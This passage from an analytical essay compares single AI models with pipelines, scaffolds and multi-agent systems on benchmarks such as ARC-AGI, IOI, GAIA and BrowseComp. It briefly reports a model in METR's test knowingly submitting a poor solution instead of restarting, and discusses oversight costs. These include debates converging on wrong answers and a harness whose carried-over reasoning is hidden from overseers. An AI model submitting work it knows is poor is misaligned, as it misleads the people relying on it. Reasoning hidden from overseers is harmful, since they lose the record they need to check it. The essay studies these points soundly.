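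*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a pipeline that one independent researcher built around three companies' models, mainly GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. It makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. In eight, the models read the grids as text; in ten, they look at pictures of the grids; and in eleven, they write a program to perform the transformation. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the system skips the rest. Otherwise, three GPT-5.2 calls act as judges. Each reads every attempt with its full reasoning and picks its top two answers, and a points system turns these picks into the final two guesses.

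On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced that Land's system had scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90, and the best single commercial model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72. Another pipeline, which the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54.0% at $30.57, while Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31.1%. Two separate teams had therefore gained at least 20 points over the models they used, though Land's system cost about 20 times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 alone.

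Nine days after Land's result, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an ordinary model without the Deep Think mode, scored 77.1% at $0.96 per puzzle, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is better than Land's pipeline at about a fortieth of the price. Failed requests to OpenAI's servers had raised Land's cost by forcing many paid retries, but even his own run on the public puzzles, at $19.69 each, cost about twenty times as much as the new model. The reversal was slower than the nine days suggest, because Land had submitted his system on 15 December, so its models were two months old when Deep Think's result came out.

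Deep Think probably owed something to parallel search too, since Luong and Lockhart described the mode as using it in 2025. There is less reason to suspect hidden structure in Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a separate collection of tests, it scored much higher than its predecessor while using about as many tokens, which *Gemini Takes the Lead* interprets as a sign that the model had improved and wasn't merely computing more.

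Land expected the same design to score higher still with stronger models, but thought its lead over the best model inside it would probably narrow. He did not get to test either prediction on the new models.

Land's records also show how much different parts of the pipeline contributed. The system solved 128 of the 167 test grids in the public set. Choosing the most common answers by vote would have solved 120, so the judges and their occasional composite answers added eight. At least one attempt was right on 144 grids. Most of the score therefore came from making many varied attempts, each with the whole puzzle in view. Land found that prescribing a reasoning template, or breaking a puzzle into steps in simple ways, made the attempts more alike and the results worse. He still thought decomposition might help with the puzzles the system never solved, many of which need a long series of inferences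 that depend on one another.

The defeat of Land's pipeline shows that a stronger model can replace a panel of weaker ones. That is not quite the same as replacing a tree of small steps, and the difference matters for the alignment plans in the previous section. Land's pipeline is explicit decomposition only in that generation and judging are separate calls. It has nothing like the small isolated steps of factored cognition.

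### Does the newer model still gain from a pipeline?

The three cases so far support the modest claim, though the mathematics case perhaps does so only partly, because the problems changed. They can't support the strong claim, because no one put the newer model into the older pipeline. Other results from 2026 provide more direct evidence on the strong claim, and most of them count against it.

Nvidia's entry for the 2026 informatics olympiad is an engineered pipeline. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, GenCorrect, which is built around two models, the small Nano-CC and the much larger Ultra-CC. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs. The system submits ten that differ from one another, and the official evaluator returns a score for each subtask. The prompt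 for the next round contains the best scores so far and three earlier programs that complement one another.

On the 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3 points, single attempts averaged 291 points for Nano-CC and 304 for Ultra-CC. After five rounds they reached 468 and 502. Between the first round and the fifth, the small model gained 108 points and the large one 158. If stronger models benefited less from a pipeline, the large model should have gained less. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the small one had received far more training on contest problems. Still, this is a direct measurement on fixed models, which the o3 comparison lacked.

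Much of the gain comes from working within the contest's limit on submissions. If the rules had allowed Nvidia to submit 200 independent programs per problem and keep the best result for each subtask, the same models would have averaged 461 and 505 without any refinement. The evaluator's scores also provide information that a model can't get by reasoning alone. Human contestants get the same scores and use them the same way.

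In the live 2026 contest, Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The olympiad did not supervise the run, which used up to 760 graphics processors. The engineers had added a larger final round with 1,000 programs per problem, model-written test inputs and a scoring script, much as OpenAI had done in 2024. Five later runs without these additions averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the extra engineering may not have helped. Instead of dividing the problems into subtasks by hand, the engineers gave the model all the subtasks at once and let it choose which to work on, which they found took far fewer attempts. Ultra-CC therefore dropped the manual division used in o1-ioi but kept the large-scale search, which is consistent with Sutton's view that search and learning are among the methods that last.

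The evidence is weaker for general office-style work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model used three scaffolds: a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, one that wrote a plan before carrying it out, and one with separate planner, actor and rater roles. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models, but the largest gap between scaffolds, 28 percentage points on the harder questions, was for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models tested. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same questions was 6 points.

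Two features of the design make the 28-point difference hard to interpret. The simple loop, which fell behind for Opus, had different tools from the two structured scaffolds, so the tools may explain some of the difference. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off to save money, so a written plan could be substituting for the model's own chain of thought. The result shows that scaffolds still matter for strong models that answer without long reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about models that reason at length.

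METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, compared scaffolds while letting the models use their own reasoning. Its usual scaffolds are a simple loop called ReAct and a more elaborate one called Triframe, in which an advisor suggests a strategy before each action, several model calls propose actions and several more rate them. Critics suspected that METR was underrating the models by not using commercial coding tools, which developers tune for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

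Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the data to estimate the role of chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus in Claude Code barely changed its result. In one run the model made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of starting again. This comparison is the best support for a weaker form of the strong claim, that elaborate scaffolds add little to a capable reasoning model. But it covers only two models, METR's adaptation of the commercial tools was rough, and people normally check the tools' work. Preliminary results also suggested that GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct, and that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct.

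The largest scaffold effect was on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles. The model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model in September 2026, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context management. That run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the lower-scoring one.

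OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor score of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each move the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some short notes. When the history grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning from one action to the next and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens.

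The harness still mattered with a better model. Newspapers and websites compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, and switching to OpenAI's harness added another 37. Under the standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons. Under OpenAI's, the setting hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none".

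This is evidence against the strong claim only if any supporting software counts as a pipeline. OpenAI's harness lets one long line of reasoning continue across hundreds of actions without dividing the task, whereas the standard harness broke the work into steps with limited context. If anything, the 37 points measure what Astra lost when each step could see only the notes from previous steps. The comparison was not a fair trial of decomposition, since nobody designed the standard harness to split up a game well, and Astra wrote its own notes.

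However, ARC Prize could follow those notes well enough to explain Astra's shorthand, in which a line such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a sequence of planned moves. It cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's harness carries between actions. An outside overseer choosing between the two would have had to give up either 37 points of performance or a record of everything that passed from one step to the next.

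## At equal compute, do several agents beat one reasoning model?

Land's pipeline cost about twenty times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 alone. Its gain may have come partly from how it arranges its calls and partly from making more of them. A compute-matched comparison can separate the two effects, but the result depends on the task and on what the researchers hold equal.

### Why one greedy call is the wrong baseline

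Papers on multi-agent systems often use a single greedy call as their baseline because it is simple and needs little compute. In a greedy call, the model picks the most probable token at each step. But $K$ agents that exchange messages for $T$ rounds make about $KT$ calls, and extra calls help even if no agent reads another's work. You can ask one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and take the most common answer. This method, called self-consistency, usually beats a single call.

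*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of published comparisons, illustrates the problem with a study of debate by Choi, Zhu and Li. In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, one call averaged 67.0%, a two-round debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five agents' first answers, given before they read one another's, averaged 74.7%. Comparing the debate only with the single call would show a 4.5-point gain, but the rest of the debate after those first answers used more tokens and lowered the score by about three points.

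A simple model in the audit illustrates how discussion can make agents less accurate. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents start out right, that share is expected to change by $(1-p)a - pb$, so it falls when $p$ is greater than $a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, the threshold is 60%. A starting share of 40% would rise to 50% after one round, but a share of 70% would fall to 65%. Real agents probably don't switch at fixed rates regardless of how many others disagree with them, but the model helps explain why stronger agents may have less to gain from discussion.

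In the audit, agents are judged to gain nothing from communicating if a system without communication, like the vote over first answers, does at least as well with no more resources. Showing a gain requires the agents to beat a system that had at least as many resources.

A fair vote therefore needs more samples than the debate has calls, because debating agents also spend tokens on reading. Suppose that one independent sample uses $c$ tokens of prompt and $\ell$ tokens of output, and that in each round after the first, every agent also reads what the other $K-1$ agents wrote in the previous round. The whole debate uses $KT(c+\ell) + (T-1)K(K-1)\ell$ tokens. Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that use the same number of tokens:

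$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

With five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, the calls use as much compute as $5 \times 2 = 10$ samples, and reading the other agents' messages adds the equivalent of $1 \times 5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 10$ more, so the fair comparison is with a vote over 20 samples. If prompts and outputs are 500 tokens each, both methods use 20,000 tokens, while a vote over five samples uses only 5,000. A third round raises the total to 35 samples. If agents reread all earlier messages in every round, including their own, instead of only the latest ones from the other agents, three rounds are equivalent to 52.5 samples.

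This formula counts tokens read and tokens written equally, although providers usually charge less for reading. It also assumes that agents pass on everything they write. If a reasoning model thinks for thousands of tokens but passes on only one sentence, the other agents have much less to read and the matching vote is smaller.

### A test with equal thinking tokens

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) matched single-agent and multi-agent systems on thinking tokens only. They used multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, and they kept only the four-link questions from MuSiQue. The models answered without search tools. They tested two open models, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1,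 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model graded each answer against the known one.

The single agent was one call with the whole thinking budget, and the workers in each of the five multi-agent designs shared that same budget. Two of these designs split the question into parts. In the sequential design, a planner call broke it into ordered steps, a worker did each step after reading the results of the earlier ones, and an aggregator call wrote the answer. In the subtask-parallel design, the workers did independent parts at the same time. The other three designs gave workers the full question. The parallel-roles design had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge call picked one answer.

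The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the four models and two collections.

| Thinking budget | One call | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
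| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single call has the best average at every budget from 500 tokens up. At 10,000 tokens, the designs that give every worker the full question come within a point of it, while the two that split the question are still about three to four points behind.

The budget is a cap, though, and the single call stops well below it. On FRAMES with a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens, Qwen3 used about 1,300 in a single call and scored 26.3%. The ensemble got the same score but used about 5,600. In Kokotajlo's terms, the ensemble is as performance-competitive as the single call but less cost-competitive.

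The sequential design did worse than that with the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue. It scored between 32% and 33.2% at every budget, while the single call rose from 29.4% to 41.7%. This plateau is evidence against decomposition, but it comes from one weak planner on one kind of question. The planner's prompt asked for as few steps as possible, and the workers together used only about 1,100 of their 10,000 tokens.

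In Tran and Kiela's comparison on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000, only the single call was right on 124 questions and only the sequential system was right on 72. The sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single call had missed, but more often it led away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single call got right, the sequential system had the right answer in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

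One exception to the paper's title is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the plain single call at all six budgets, by 3 to 10 points. Tran and Kiela thought Gemini was not using its full budget, so they also tried a single call prompted to identify ambiguities and compare at least two interpretations before answering. This closed most of the gap. At a budget of 5,000 tokens, the plain call scored 41.9%, the longer-thinking call 45.5% and debate 47.0%. According to Google's API, the plain call used 1,526 thinking tokens, the longer-thinking call 2,260 and debate 4,644, so debate may have won by using more tokens.

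### Faults in the budget count

Tran and Kiela found that they couldn't rely on those counts. The open models stayed within their caps, but Gemini's interface treats the requested budget as a guide. With a budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue questions, the interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for a single call to Gemini 2.5 Flash. That was 4.7 times the length of the displayed thoughts, which averaged 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens. The displayed text also hardly grew when the budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. At the same requested budget, the sequential system displayed more thinking than the single call. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 1,000 tokens, for example, it displayed about 693 tokens against 390. Tran and Kiela matched the requested budget because it was the only quantity they could control.

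These faults help explain why the multi-agent designs won at the smallest budget. Across the 96 comparisons from Tran and Kiela that the audit uses, multi-agent systems lead by 7.7 points at 100 tokens and trail by 1.2 to 3.5 points from 500 tokens up. Most of the lead at 100 tokens comes from Gemini. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the sequential design led by 28.6 points, but the interface reported 281 thinking tokens for the sequential system and 84 for the single call. On the open models, where both sides did use about 100 tokens, the sequential design led by only 0.7 to 3.4 points. Several calls could plausibly help at 100 tokens, since a chain of thought that short ends before it makes much progress.

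Tran and Kiela also removed the cap and compared the single call with the sequential design on five versions of Gemini. The newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1% with a single call and 48.9% with the sequential design, and the two were just as close on both Gemini 2.5 models. This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who wants readable intermediate steps, because it suggests that the steps need not reduce accuracy. However, inconsistency between runs weakens the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.8% with a single call capped at 10,000 tokens but 29.6% with no cap, a larger difference than most of the gaps between designs.

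### What the data processing inequality proves

Tran and Kiela also have a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that agents in a multi-agent system pass on. The agents write $M$ from $C$, perhaps with some randomness, so once you know $C$, $M$ tells you nothing more about $Y$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much learning $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The information that $C$ and $M$ together carry about $Y$ can be written in two ways:

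$$I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;M \mid C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C \mid M)$$

The term $I(Y;M \mid C)$ is zero because $M$ adds no information about $Y$ once $C$ is known, and $I(Y;C \mid M)$ can't be negative. Therefore $I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$, which is the data processing inequality. The lowest achievable error with $C$ is also no higher than with only $M$, because someone who has $C$ can write the message $M$ themselves and then apply the best rule for answering from it.

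This is correct, but it bounds information, not computation. The "best possible rule" may be one that no model could carry out. For example, a very large number determines its two prime factors, so a message listing them adds no information, but it saves the reader the work of finding them. The proof doesn't account for the thinking budget. The same reasoning would show that a chain of thought is useless, since the model writes it from the question, but chains of thought clearly help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that all have the same evidence and points out the same limit. A model with limited computation improves when it computes more, and exchanging messages is one way to compute more. Whether exchanging messages is a better use of tokens than voting has to be measured.

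The argument also assumes that a single agent uses its whole context, which real models don't do reliably. Tran and Kiela account for this by replacing $C$ with a damaged version of it, so the inequality no longer determines which side should win. They then let Qwen3 write up to 1,000 thinking tokens, corrupted that text, and had the model answer from the corrupted version. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential multi-agent system 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the order reversed, at 20.0% and 22.5%. Adding 30 irrelevant sentences did not reverse the order. Because the experiment corrupts the model's own reasoning, it doesn't show what happens when the context is full of long documents, which is a more common reason to split up work.

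Finally, the proof requires that everything in the messages comes from $C$. If subagents read web pages that the single agent never opened, their messages can contain information it doesn't have. On the other hand, the workers in Tran and Kiela's sequential design lose very little. Each one receives the original question, the full plan and the earlier steps' results, so it lacks only the earlier workers' private reasoning.

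### The audit of nine studies

The PACE audit collects 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's. It contains 474 comparisons with either a sampled baseline, such as a majority vote, or a baseline with a matched budget. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average in these comparisons and did no better than the baseline in 74% of them. They scored lower on average in all eight studies with such baselines. In the ninth, which plots cost and accuracy without matching compute on each question, they scored 2 points higher.

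In 318 comparisons, the multi-agent system can be measured against both a greedy call and a sampled baseline. It beat the greedy call in 123 of them, but 53 of those wins disappeared against the sampled baseline. On average, the multi-agent systems trailed even the greedy call, the easier baseline, by 3.2 points.

The 4.2-point figure overstates the deficit the audit found for agents at equal compute. Agents trailed sampled baselines, which may have used more or less compute, by an average of 5.1 points. They trailed baselines with a matched budget or a shared limit by 1.2 points, which is closer to a tie, but only two studies supply those comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also warns that the nine studies are not a random sample. Six were designed as sceptical tests of claims for multi-agent systems, and leaving out the largest one shrinks the overall deficit to 2.9 points. The statistical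 model's range for a new study includes results in which the agents come out ahead.

The audit also includes an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a three-round debate among five copies scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% using 13,982. Given the uncertainty, debate could still be up to 3.5 points better than voting at equal tokens. More worrying for oversight, all the agents agreed on a wrong answer at the end of the debate in 16.4% of questions, against 2.4% for five independent samples. An overseer who treats agreement as a sign of correctness would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

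The experiment's second task splits the evidence between agents, which is when communication should help most. Five agents choose between four candidates. All of them see four criteria that favour the wrong candidate, and each sees two of the six further criteria that favour the right one. Debate scored 18.2% and a vote over five samples 7.7%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. A single call that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% with only 777 tokens. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. The model was small, and stronger ones may share evidence better, but if all the evidence fits into one context, there is no reason to split it up.

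### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

The audit leaves out the largest gain in its own corpus. It includes 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all on programming and command-line tasks, because matched results for each model could be read off only for those tasks. Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and MIT, tested 260 configurations. They ran nine models (eight on two of the benchmarks) as a single agent and in four multi-agent layouts. In the independent layout, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking or voting. The other three layouts are centralised, decentralised and a hybrid of the two.

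For each benchmark, the table shows the single agent's average success rate and the change relative to it for the best and worst layouts.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best layout | Worst layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
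| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On the financial tasks, the centralised layout raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. A single agent searched for news, then for company filings, and ran out of turns before it had looked at much of either. With an orchestrator, one agent could read news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effects on operations. The independent layout, whose agents never exchange messages, had a relative gain of 57%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from searching in parallel rather than from coordination.

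PlanCraft's tasks are sequential. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralised system had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Their messages used up budget the agents needed for planning. Splitting the work also seems to hurt in software. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

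Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations to predict when more agents help. They found that the benefit shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises, and becomes a loss above about 45%. The exact threshold is uncertain because it comes from dividing one coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236, and the first is not distinguishable from zero. The threshold predicted correctly in 15 of 16 checks on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though each success rate there rests on only 20 tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version of the paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. More agents can also hurt when the single agent scores below the threshold, as on Terminal-Bench, where the centralised layout did 19% worse than the single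 agent.

In the paper, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and the centralised layout only 4.4 times, apparently because the orchestrator checks work before combining it. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more answers were wrong. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks on average, 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4%. Once the regression included the other factors, error amplification had no significant effect of its own, but its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant.

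The full regression has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates on configurations it wasn't fitted to. A much simpler version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The regression is better at ranking layouts, and picks the best one in 87% of held-out cases, but only for benchmarks it was fitted on.

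The compute may also not have been equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens for every layout, but they also give the multi-agent systems token budgets of 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. The centralised layout took 27.7 turns on average, against 7.2 for the single agent. They didn't compare the multi-agent systems with a vote over several single-agent runs. Extra compute may therefore explain some of the gain in finance, but not all of it, because the same layouts lost badly on PlanCraft.

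### When several agents have the best chance

Several agents are most likely to win when the parts of a task need different information and can be done at the same time, and a single agent does badly because it can't gather everything within its limits. Financial analysis met all these conditions, and Anthropic reported a 90.2% gain from subagents on research questions, which are similar work. When every step of a task depends on the last, splitting it among agents mostly adds messages, although voting on every step may still help if the chain is very long.

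The audit suggests two other ways agents might improve their results. One is to use an outside check, such as running the code, to keep good corrections and reject bad ones. A fair test must give the single agent the same check. The other is to combine models that make different mistakes, but the evidence for this is weak so far. In the audit's experiment, mixing Llama and Qwen models made their errors less alike but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of mixed models did 12.6 points worse on average than teams using only the stronger model, and that mixed decentralised teams did 2 points better.

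These experiments don't cover the strongest models of 2026. The newest model Tran and Kiela tested is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which they ran in one multi-agent design on questions without tools. The newest models in the main experiments by Kim and colleagues are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their threshold implies that stronger models should gain less from extra agents on any given benchmark, but it doesn't establish what happens on new tasks hard enough to bring the single agent's score back below 45%.

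The experiments also don't test strict factored cognition, in which each step sees only its own fragment of the problem. In both of Tran and Kiela's designs that split the question, every worker could still read all of it. How much accuracy a system loses under the strict restriction at equal compute remains an open question.

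## What do subagents add in deployed research and coding tools?

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, published opposite advice a day apart. Anthropic reported that a lead agent with subagents did almost twice as well on research questions as one agent alone, while Cognition told developers not to build multi-agent systems. The two positions are partly compatible, because Anthropic's subagents mostly read and Cognition was worried about agents that write. Neither company compared the two approaches with equal compute, so their reports show what deployed systems achieve but not how much of it comes from splitting the work.

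### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the feature that lets its chatbot Claude research a question on the web. A lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan outside its own context, because the software truncates a context that grows past 200,000 tokens. It then writes a brief for each subagent and usually starts three to five at once. Each subagent searches in its own context, judges what it finds, adjusts its next query and returns its findings. In the post's example, the subagents look for companies that make AI agents and send back a list, so the lead agent never sees the pages they read. The lead agent combines the results and decides whether to start more subagents. Once it has enough information, a separate agent matches the report's claims to their sources and adds the citations.

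The quality of the lead agent's briefs matters a lot. At first the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's engineers changed the lead agent's prompt so that each brief states an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task. Early versions also sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so the prompt now suggests one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

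The lead agent waits for every subagent in a batch to finish. Until then, it can't redirect them and they can't coordinate with one another, so a subagent that discovers something important can't pass it on.

### What the 90.2% gain measures

On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a multi-agent system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents, whereas the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The 90.2% is a relative gain, and Anthropic's post doesn't report either system's score, so the gain could be from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%.

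The multi-agent system also had more compute. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. These are averages over ordinary use, not figures from the evaluation. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

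Anthropic didn't report a compute-matched comparison. The BrowseComp analysis, which comes from a different test, shows that performance rises with token use, but not whether tokens help more when split across several contexts than when used in one. Experiments with matched budgets mostly found no advantage to splitting them, but those experiments used questions that fit in one context and needed no searching.

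Anthropic has since published scores for both arrangements on BrowseComp itself. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 83.73% for the best single agent and 86.57% for the multi-agent system. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard of published results, lists 84.3% and 88.5% for Opus 4.8. Subagents removed about a sixth of the single agent's errors with Opus 4.6 and about a quarter with Opus 4.8. These gains are much smaller than 90.2%, but the single agents had already answered more than four in five questions correctly, which left no room for a gain that large.

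The next model then overtook the older multi-agent system without using subagents itself. According to Steel.dev, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. Its software used compaction, summarising the context whenever it reached 200,000 tokens, so the agent could keep working well beyond the limit of one context. As in the programming and puzzle contests, the newer model might still gain from subagents of its own.

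### Cognition's case against parallel writers

Anthropic's 2025 post says that most coding tasks suit subagents less well than research does, because fewer of their parts can run in parallel. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025), who works at Cognition, explains the difficulty in more detail with a hypothetical agent that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands its brief and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in Flappy Bird. A final agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

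Copying the user's request into each brief only partly helps. By the time the agent splits the task, it may have talked with the user for several turns and looked through files, and any of those details could affect what the request means. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share their full records, not just individual messages. But even two subagents with the same full history can choose different visual styles, since neither can see what the other is doing. His second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions. A subagent writing code makes choices that the brief didn't cover, and subagents working in parallel make them differently.

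Yan recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence, with another model to compress its history if the task is very long. He pointed out that in mid-2025 Claude Code started subagents only one at a time and usually only to answer questions, which kept their searching out of the main agent's context. He also discussed a 2024 approach in which a large model described an edit in words and a small model rewrote the file to match. The small model misread slight ambiguities in the instructions, and by 2025 developers usually had one model decide on the edit and make it.

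Ten months later Cognition was running several kinds of multi-agent system, but *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) still advised letting only one agent write. In the arrangement Yan found most useful, a second agent reviews Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a set of proposed changes to a codebase), about 58% of them severe. Devin then uses the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on.

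The review works best when the reviewer has seen none of the writer's context, which seems to contradict the principle of sharing everything. Yan explains that a reviewer without the instructions must reason backwards from the code, and so questions choices that the writer took for granted. The reviewer also starts with a short context, and models make worse decisions as their contexts grow. Cognition published no figures for a reviewer that shares the context, or for a single agent that uses the same number of tokens to reread its own work, so the size of the effect is unknown.

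Cognition also tried letting its small, fast model SWE-1.5 consult a stronger one when stuck. The results were disappointing because the small model was bad at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. Pairing two strong models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, worked better. For larger jobs, a manager agent now divides the work among several Devins. Managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and an agent would assume that the others could see information it hadn't sent them. Yan attributes this partly to training, in which models hadn't needed to report to one another. He considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

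### Porting Bun

The largest counterexample to single-agent writing came a month after Yan's second post. Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, where programmers release memory by hand, and small mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust is similarly fast and catches many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the work alone, using about 50 workflows in Claude Code that ran as many as 64 copies of Claude at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so his account also advertises his employer's product.

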